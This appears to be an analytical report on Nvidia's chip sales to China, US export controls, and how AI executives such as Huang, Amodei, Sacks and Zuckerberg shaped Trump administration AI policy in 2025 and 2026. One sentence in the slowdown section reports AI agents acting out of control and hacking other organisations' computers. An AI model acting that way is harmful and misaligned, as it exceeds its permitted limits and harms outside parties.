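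IDC's figure contradicts Huang, who often says that Nvidia's share in China has gone from 95 per cent to zero. It is also hard to reconcile with the very few H200s Nvidia had delivered by July. IDC may have counted weaker chips that need no licence, or chips that reached China through other companies. Huang may be counting only Nvidia's own sales of advanced chips. His "zero" is therefore a poor measure of how many Nvidia chips Chinese developers are using.

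The fall in Nvidia's share supports part of Huang's argument, since Chinese companies that could not get enough Nvidia chips turned to other suppliers. It also suggests that CUDA ties them to Nvidia less than he implies. In his interview with Patel, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel replied that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any company's chips. Huang answered that developers might in future design their models to work best on Huawei's. This is possible, but only a large and lasting difference in performance would shut American chips out of other countries.

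Huang also overstates how many developers are at stake. He told Stratechery that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that many of them work at American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but then spoke of China as the market "where 50% of the developers are". The researchers at American companies will keep using American chips whatever Washington lets Nvidia sell to China.

Even if Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia, the benefit to America might be small. Hiscott argues that the 5G comparison fails because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, while a buyer of AI chips can run any model on them. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open-source models, and many Western companies run Qwen on American chips. Chris McGuire made a similar point at the Council on Foreign Relations. He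 wants American technology to dominate the world, by which he means American models running on American cloud services as well as American chips.

Washington could also use China's dependence as leverage by threatening to cut off supplies, but Beijing knows this. Lutnick said in 2025 that America wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. David Cowan, a conservative critic of Nvidia, notes in Compact that Beijing then moved to restrict imports of the H20.

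### Would China build its own chips faster without Nvidia's?

Huang argues that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, 86 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IDC data reported by Reuters and relayed in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 over the same period, twice Huawei's gain of about 265,000. Other Chinese suppliers gained too. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the market for AI servers.

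Some outside analysts also think the controls have sped up China's chip development. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes Beijing's response as an "all-out effort" to develop its own chips, although it also says that keeping the most advanced technology from China makes sense. Michael Horowitz, a critic of the H200 decision, conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls encourage substitutes and generally only buy time.

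The opposing view is that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States does. Jessica Brandt, another speaker at the briefing, said China had decided to do so long ago for strategic reasons. Horowitz said that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by flooding their home market had failed for twenty or thirty years in every other kind of product.

China's response to the H20 and H200 is the best evidence for this view. Beijing was already steering companies towards Chinese chips by the time Trump agreed to the H200 sales, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Chinese programmers can't come to rely on chips that their government won't let their employers import.

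Doshi offered a different explanation in December 2025. He thought Beijing had refused the H20 to get a better chip, and that the H200 offer had rewarded the tactic. Beijing could now be holding out for Blackwell. But it was still restricting the H200 almost a year later, which suggests it also wants to protect Huawei. Either way, Huang cannot assume that permission from Washington will win back the Chinese market.

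There is also a practical limit on how fast China can expand chip production. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written just after the H200 decision, that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity. American and allied controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China, and a separate control restricts the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei already could not meet demand, so taking Nvidia out of the market would not have let Huawei make many more chips right away. Guaranteed customers could still help Huawei over several years by paying for research and giving programmers a reason to improve its software.

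Huawei's output has roughly matched McGuire's main forecast so far. He assumed it would make a million AI chips in 2026, or two million if it did extremely well. If it ships as many in the second half of the year as in the first, the total will be about 1.14 million. Hiscott cited forecasts that Huawei's production would fall in 2026 unless it could import more memory. Shipments rose, though Huawei may have been selling chips it had made earlier.

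### Do the sales narrow America's lead?

Estimates of the H200's advantage vary widely, partly because people compare it with different chips. McGuire told reporters that it was six times better than the best chip available to China, but his written analysis makes clear that he was comparing it with the H20. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation, puts the gap between the H200 and Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 30 per cent.

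| Comparison | Advantage of the first chip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and H20 | more than 6 times | McGuire |
| H200 and Ascend 910C | about 1.3 times | Carnegie Endowment |
| H100 and Ascend 910C, in DeepSeek's assessment | about 1.7 times | McGuire |
| Nvidia's best and Huawei's best, late 2025 | about 5 times | McGuire |
| Nvidia's best and Huawei's best, late 2027 (forecast) | about 17 times | McGuire |

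The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has similar processing power but slower memory. McGuire's forecast for 2027 is based on the two companies' published plans, in which Huawei does not expect to match the H200 until the end of that year.

The number of chips matters as much as their quality, because developers train large AI models on many thousands of chips at once. The Huawei system that worried the White House, CloudMatrix, combines 384 of the company's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. McGuire accepts that Huawei markets the system as a rival to Nvidia's, but he calculates that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable systems. He estimates that, even on generous assumptions, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

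The main argument against the sales is that America's lead in AI depends on computing power. McGuire thinks China equals or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed to train the most advanced models has grown about fourfold each year since 2018, and DeepSeek has repeatedly said that computing power is its main constraint.

Huang's assessment is similar. At CSIS he said that America was "generations ahead" in chips and about six months ahead in the most advanced models. He thought China was ahead in energy, construction speed and open-source models. But Huang concludes that America should spread its strongest product as widely as possible, while McGuire wants to keep it from China.

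Supporters of the sales reply that China gets only older chips, a policy that ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* calls "strategic obsolescence". But *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, estimates that Chinese laboratories could use the H200, an older chip, to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones. Training a model on H200s would cost roughly 50 per cent more than on the newest chips, but a government that thinks AI is strategically vital might gladly pay that.

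McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. But he acknowledged at the briefing that a single H200 makes no difference and that a reasonable number might do little strategic harm.

Actual sales have been far smaller. If China has received about 80,000 H200s, as Nvidia's revenue suggests, they provide as much computing power as 100,000 to 135,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or around a fifth of Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026. If all 879,000 chips that Washington approved had arrived, they would have equalled 1.1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, at least as much as Huawei supplies in a year. These figures are rough, since Huawei sells several models and the approvals include AMD's chips. Even so, the sales have not narrowed America's lead much so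 far, mainly because Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved.

Horowitz thought the best defence of the H200 decision was that if competition over AI lasts a generation, no single chip is likely to decide it, and America may as well earn money from exports. The argument is reasonable if AI improves gradually, but much weaker if a lead of a few months could give one country a decisive advantage, for instance in finding security holes in the other's software.

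Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang told Patel that comparing AI to enriched uranium was "lunacy". Amodei's comparison is strained, since companies use most AI chips for ordinary business. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic buys AI chips and competes with Chinese developers.

### Selling less, or renting

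Some critics of the H200 decision would allow limited sales. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes letting American companies sell chips to China that are no better than the best it can mass-produce. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of America's faster progress. This would meet Huang's concern about abandoning the market, though Beijing would have even less reason to let the chips in.

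Brandt and Hiscott prefer renting, which would let Chinese companies use chips in data centres run by American firms. Those firms could check their customers and cut them off, and would earn continuing income from each chip. But renting still gives Chinese developers computing power. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called their remote use of advanced American chips in Southeast Asia "unacceptable", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

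### Where the interests coincide

Nvidia's interests and the country's overlap most in the American market. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia profits from this spending, and the country gets data centres that its own companies control.

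Even within the United States, Nvidia's interests and the country's are not identical. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, and much of that money comes from American companies that would like to pay less. Brands argues that Washington would depend less on Nvidia if two or three American companies were competing to design the best chips. That competition would benefit the country but hurt Nvidia.

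Sales to allies and partners also usually benefit both Nvidia and the United States. They earn money for Nvidia and make it harder for Chinese companies to build the world's AI infrastructure. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. But if the foreign owner rents the chips to Chinese developers, the benefit to America shrinks, while Nvidia earns the same amount. Hiscott reports that ByteDance and Alibaba already rent large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

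### Where they part

Nvidia's interests conflict most clearly with the country's over chip sales to China. Nvidia gains when Chinese and American developers compete, because both need more chips to keep up, but the United States may lose if the Chinese developers catch up. Wilson's argument that General Motors was too big for its interests to differ from the country's doesn't resolve this conflict, because Nvidia could be vital to the American economy and still profit from a sale that weakens America's position.

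Members of both parties in Congress have made this objection. Warren (2026), in *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk". She said the company had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", but this seems to be the number approved rather than delivered. At the same hearing, Scott told Huang that profit would "never come before patriotism". In Compact, Cowan argues that Nvidia cannot please both Washington and Beijing and that Huang "needs to pick a side".

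A second conflict arises when Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, because selling a chip to China may then make an American company wait for one. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, rejects this in CSIS's *Export Controls*, arguing that Nvidia can't switch production between the H200 and its newest system, Vera Rubin, because they use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. This is a good answer for Vera Rubin, but Howell does not make the same comparison for Blackwell, the generation between them. He also writes that Nvidia is giving priority to capacity for newer chips, which would be unnecessary if the older and newer chips shared no production resources. American buyers probably lose less than one chip for each chip exported, but they may still lose some.

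Nvidia's interests and those of the United States also differ over the cost of enforcing export controls. In December 2025 Huang joked at CSIS that he "really would love to see" someone smuggle his company's latest systems, which weigh two tons. A year later he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Hiscott cites estimates that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024.

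Nvidia pays for its own compliance staff, and Huang told the Senate that the company had developed software to help detect smuggling. But he said that no company could stop smuggling alone, so taxpayers must pay for investigators and prosecutors. If Nvidia wrongly trusts a buyer, it still gets paid for the chips, while the country bears most of the risk from their use. Turning away a questionable buyer costs Nvidia little while other customers are waiting, but would cost much more if demand fell.

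## Have AI company leaders shaped White House rules on AI?

Nvidia mainly wants the government to allow sales. The companies that build AI models have asked the White House for a wider range of things, including protection from state laws, help with electricity and sometimes stricter rules for themselves. They made many of these requests in public, so readers can compare them with what the White House later did.

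### What the companies asked for in 2025

In January 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. The White House asked for comments in February and received more than 10,000, including submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in March. It published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July.

| Main request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
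| Faster permits and more electricity for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes |
| More use of AI by the government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes |
| Support for models that anyone can download | Meta | Yes |
| Help with selling American AI to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | Yes |
| Federal testing of models for security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI if voluntary | Yes, but voluntary |
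| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly: less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Partly: better enforcement, but no ban on the H20 |
| Protection for training AI on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No |

The companies got most of what they wanted from the plan, but that is weak evidence that they influenced it. Trump had cancelled Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office, and his January order had already made American dominance the goal. The companies could see what the administration wanted and ask for that. OpenAI, for example, presented its requests as ways to stay ahead of China. The plan had more than 90 proposed actions, so almost anyone who wrote in could find something they liked. Electricity companies and builders also wanted more data centres. Sacks and Kratsios,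 who oversaw the plan, may have agreed with the industry before they read any submissions.

The requests that the White House had less reason to grant are better evidence of the companies' influence. Protection from copyright claims could have saved three of the companies a great deal of money, but the plan doesn't mention it. Trump did take their side in his speech that day, arguing that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learn from. But the speech had no legal force, and the courts were already hearing authors' lawsuits.

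Anthropic got part of what it wanted on chips, although its leaders had much less personal access to Trump than Huang did. The plan recommends checking where exported chips end up and closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. But a week earlier, in the decision that mattered most to Nvidia, officials had promised the company its H20 licences, which Anthropic opposed.

Under the plan, the government should also buy only AI models that are free of "top-down ideological bias", a new condition for developers that was not among the four companies' main requests. The submissions may have affected some details of the plan, but what Trump and his advisers already believed is enough to explain its general direction.

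### The order against state AI laws

OpenAI complained in its submission that state legislatures were considering 781 AI bills. It proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on testing in return for relief from state rules. Congress considered a cruder version, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a federal law that would replace most state rules.

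OpenAI and Google had asked for a single national rule, but the order could not create one because a president cannot cancel a state law by himself. Instead, the companies got a government willing to go to court on their side. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

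This order is better evidence of influence than the Action Plan because Trump signed it despite having political reasons to leave the matter alone. Almost every senator had voted against the ban, and some Republican governors wanted to keep their own AI laws. But Sacks had been arguing for the policy from inside the White House, and Trump may have agreed with him that fifty sets of rules would slow America down. If so, he could have signed the same order without hearing from any chief executive.

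Not all AI companies wanted to stop states from regulating AI either. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025 as too blunt. By May 2026 OpenAI was trying to get states to pass AI regulations, and the White House had given it "a green light" to do so, according to people who spoke to Semafor. If they are right, the White House may object less to a state's AI regulation when a company with good access wants it.

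### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

The strongest case of a phone call changing an AI rule is the security order that Trump eventually signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that could find security holes in the computers of banks, hospitals and governments, and had refused to release it publicly. Officials responded by drafting an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release.

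Trump was going to sign the order on 21 May. The White House had invited the heads of the biggest technology companies, and some were already on their way to Washington, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

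News organisations disagree about who changed Trump's mind. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) sets out the main versions. Politico and others reported that Sacks called Trump that morning, to the surprise of White House staff, and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before he had begun to worry that the voluntary review might one day become compulsory. *The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also called, and that the three men together persuaded Trump.

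Musk said this was false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said that Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but did not establish whether each call came before or after his decision. Semafor's sources said that Musk and others succeeded partly by appealing to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

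Sacks had left his White House post two months earlier, but apparently he could still reach Trump on the morning of a signing and stop it. The evidence about Sacks is good, although it comes from unnamed people. The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is disputed.

One of Axios' sources gave another explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". This is probably true, and it explains why an objection would persuade him. But it does not explain why he changed his mind that morning rather than on Wednesday, when his staff were preparing the ceremony, unless he had paid little attention to the order until then. The timing makes this case clearer than Nvidia's, because the reversal came only a few hours after the reported call.

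The effect was small, though. Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, after senior aides persuaded him that the government could not put the matter off indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The government now gets 30 days to review a model instead of 90. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14, so they got 60 of the 76 days they wanted to cut. But the review is voluntary, so a company can still refuse it.

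Little else changed between the May draft and the final order, which Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls "nearly identical". The draft already included a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the result as "a minor win for the tech industry" and for Sacks. It notes that the government still sets the standards for which models the order covers, and that many parts the industry had complained about stayed in.

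OpenAI had supported the order in May, so it got what it wanted only when Trump brought the order back after postponing the signing. Trump also had to consider voters. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI.

### The industry divides over a slowdown

In September 2026, after several cases in which AI agents had acted out of control, some of them by hacking other organisations' computers, Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. But Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and said that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

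Commercial interests only partly explain the leaders' positions on a slowdown. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. Meta's models are behind the best ones, and a company that is behind has more to lose if everyone slows down. But xAI is behind too, and Musk supported the slowdown. Amodei and Altman may have wanted to protect their lead, though a slowdown would also delay the products that earn them money.

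Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk proposed it. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules.

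AI company leaders seem to have much more influence when they push Trump in the direction he is already going. In May he listened to an industry figure who wanted less regulation, but in September he dismissed several who wanted more caution, even though the heads of four of the most important developers were asking for restraint. Huang's success with the H200 fits this pattern, since he was arguing for something Trump was already inclined to do.

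### The White House lunch of 29 September

On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the industry's leaders. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left, according to a seating chart that Trump posted online. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also came. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended too.

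The seating suggests that Trump values Huang and Musk, but it doesn't show who won the argument, because they had taken opposite sides on the slowdown. Trump had given his own view earlier that day at the launch of a government chatbot. He said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and promised not to support calls for "guardrails".

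After lunch, Trump announced that he and the company leaders had signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Nadella and Bezos did not sign.

The accord is one page long and asks for four voluntary steps. Between them, these cover:

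- "robust internal controls", which include monitoring what models can do and preventing them from hacking other systems
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- a committee of each company's board of directors to examine the internal and external auditors' reports.

The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

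Zuckerberg, who had opposed the slowdown, was the main author of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation with Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, and that Huang helped collect support for it. Five people told Politico about Zuckerberg's role, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped with the text. Meta declined to comment, but Zuckerberg had already told reporters that the company leaders drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

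This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because a chief executive drafted a document on how the government would treat his industry and the President signed it within about a week. The evidence is also better than usual because it comes from several sources, including Zuckerberg himself.

It is less clear whether Zuckerberg made the policy stricter or looser. Trump had wanted to leave AI alone, and without the accord there might have been no commitment to outside audits, so Zuckerberg may have got Trump to accept slightly more oversight than he would have chosen. But Zuckerberg may also have been trying to prevent something stricter. Several of his competitors were asking for a slowdown, and the industry was preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). A company that expects regulation has a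 good reason to write a mild version first. Both explanations could be true, and Zuckerberg's public statement that the accord was "a start" is consistent with either.

The accord placed little burden on the companies, which were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. By default, a company also chooses its own auditor, who may be reluctant to write a damaging report if they want to be hired again. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

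Amodei signed but was less enthusiastic than the others. He said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was "still under discussion". Huang said that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", which, if true, would mean there was no reason to slow down. The accord left out the slowdown that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had wanted. The day before, OpenAI had stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't, so supporters of a slowdown want everyone to do it together.

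According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the developers of the most advanced models, but it went no further.

### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

In November 2026 Amodei proposed much stricter, compulsory rules. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

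Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". The argument behind the accusation is respectable and goes back to Stigler. Regulation costs money, and a rich company can afford lawyers and testers more easily than a new competitor can, so an established company may welcome rules that seem to burden it. Anthropic is one of the richest AI developers. It also presents itself as the careful one, so it might gain customers if the law made everyone care more about safety.

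There are good replies to this charge. Amodei's plan is aimed at companies at the frontier, which already spend billions of dollars on training, so the cost of testing is unlikely to keep a newcomer out. When Sacks first made the charge, Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts smaller developers, and that many of its customers are start-ups. The waiting period could hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, because the first company to build a much stronger model would have to stop, while the companies behind it could keep working until they reached the same point. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training.

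The plan could still protect the leading companies, because a company trying to catch up would, in effect, need permission to train a model that Anthropic had already been allowed to train. Officials might also become stricter over time. Developers that let anyone download their models might find the rules especially hard to follow, because they cannot take a model back if testers later find something dangerous. Whether the plan would help or hurt Anthropic depends on details that Congress would have to write.

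That uncertainty distinguishes Anthropic's case from Nvidia's. Nvidia would support chip sales to China whether or not they were good for America, so an official can learn very little from its support. He can learn only a little more from Anthropic's support for a law that might hurt it, because the company may have judged that the benefit to its reputation outweighs the harm. On chip exports, Anthropic is in much the same position as Nvidia, since stricter controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

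Nvidia and Anthropic also differ in what they have achieved. Nvidia got its export licences, so people can argue about whether that policy meets Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. Anthropic, which spent part of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon, has not persuaded this White House to adopt Amodei's plan, so Sacks can at most accuse Anthropic of attempting capture.

Neither company's motives determine whether the policy it supports is good. If advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, a law that enriched Anthropic could still be worth having, just as the H200 sales could be sensible even though they enrich Nvidia. Both companies have supporters with no obvious stake in the outcome. Pascal, for instance, wants binding regulation and doesn't work for an AI developer.

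Sacks also accuses people who do not run AI companies. He said in May that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington", although he accepted that the concerns about the model were legitimate. These campaigners are not the regulated industry, so their influence is not capture unless they are working for the companies. They may still be wrong about the danger, or have too much influence on officials who cannot judge it. Sacks was right about their aim. He had warned that a voluntary review might become compulsory, and six months later Amodei asked Congress for compulsory testing.

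Sacks may also have a financial interest in the rules, because some of the AI companies in which his firm invests might lose money if new rules made models more expensive or delayed their release. He may sincerely believe that the rules are harmful, and Amodei that they are necessary. Unlike Amodei, Sacks reportedly got the President to postpone an AI order with one telephone call.

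## When does the President intervene in the companies?

Trump also makes demands of the companies. In August 2025 he told the chief executive of one American chip company to resign, and in November 2026 he pressed another company to reinstate its chief executive. People had raised concerns about both executives' connections to China.

### Intel and its chief executive

Intel designs chips and, unlike Nvidia, makes them in its own factories. By 2025 it had fallen behind TSMC and was losing money. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also a venture capitalist who had invested in many Chinese technology companies. In early August Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to Intel's board to ask whether these investments endangered national security. Cotton also asked about Cadence, a software company Tan used to run, which had just agreed to plead guilty to illegally selling to a Chinese military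 university.

On 7 August Trump wrote on social media that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Tan told his staff that he had always acted legally and ethically. On 11 August he went to the White House, and after the meeting Trump praised his career. On 22 August the government announced that it was taking a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel.

The government bought 433.3 million Intel shares, a tenth of the company, at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in all. The shares were trading at nearly $25, so the discount came to almost $2 billion. The government paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, most of them under a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Intel had expected to get this money without giving up any shares. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most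 matters.

Trump said that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. This implies that Tan gave up the stake to keep his job, but Lutnick had already been arguing that taxpayers should get shares in return for such grants, so he might have asked Intel for them anyway. Intel also benefited, because it got the money sooner and with fewer conditions, and the government now had a financial reason to keep it in business. But Intel warned investors that having the US government as a shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, which brought in about three quarters of its revenue.

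The government has also taken stakes in US Steel, Westinghouse and many smaller rare-earth companies, according to Madhani and Rugaber. In 1953 the Senate made Wilson sell his General Motors shares so that he would not profit from his own decisions. When the government owns the shares, the profit goes to the public, which is much less objectionable, but officials still have a reason to favour the company. Suppose a new tariff makes Intel worth $1 billion more and costs American computer buyers the same amount. The government's shares would gain about $100 million, and officials who looked only at those shares would think the tariff had been good for the country.

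### Talk of public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump suggested something similar for AI model developers. He planned to meet AI executives while the White House explored a public stake in the industry, according to *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake* (Datoc, 2026). He told reporters on 5 June that he had already spoken to executives about an arrangement that could make the American public "rich".

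Trump surprised several of the major AI companies when he said he was discussing a "partnership" with them, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. He may have spoken to some executives and not others, or mistaken a casual conversation for a negotiation. Either way, companies that had recently helped shape his security order learned from his remarks to the press that he might want part of their business.

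The case for public stakes in AI companies is reasonable. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, partly by replacing workers, a stake would give the public some of the gains. But the government also decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and delaying a release would reduce the value of its own shares. It would also have a reason to favor the companies it partly owned over their competitors.

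### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the government was different because the Pentagon was its customer. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

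Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline, and Amodei refused to give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label it a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts, and the government designed it mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

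The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected governments decide how to use their armed forces, and a supplier that can veto certain uses takes away some of that control. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by buying from another supplier. Labelling Anthropic a risk went further, since it could cost the company business with other defence contractors.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a version of the label that was based on a separate law.

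Anthropic's relations with the White House have since improved. Officials wanted early access to powerful models such as Mythos, which gave them a reason to deal with the company again. On 29 September Amodei attended Trump's lunch for AI leaders, and Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) lists him among those who spoke to reporters with Trump afterwards. The invitation shows that the White House was no longer shunning Anthropic, but it did not settle whether the Pentagon could lawfully call the company a risk.

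### How Huang lost his job

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs. The board and Congress were most concerned about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. US officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang has since told senators that he did not believe she was an agent and never gave her confidential information, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

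Trump called for Huang's return more and more firmly over the next ten days. At first he said only that he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated him, according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*. That week the board rejected Huang's offer to return. On Friday 20 November Trump openly called for Nvidia to take him back, according to AFP's *Trump calls for Nvidia's Huang to be given 'second chance'* (2026). On Sunday he repeated the call, writing that Huang's return would benefit the country as well as Nvidia.

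CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) describes an organised effort to persuade Trump to bring Huang back, and thousands of people signed an online petition. This pressure may have contributed to the President's intervention. But Madhani and Rugaber report that he began working for Huang's return almost as soon as Huang resigned, so he probably did not need much persuading.

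### The weekend calls

Trump asked Vice President Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Vance, who had worked in Silicon Valley before he entered politics, spoke privately with Huang over the weekend. He tried to obtain two assurances that the board needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and that Huang was not facing criminal charges.

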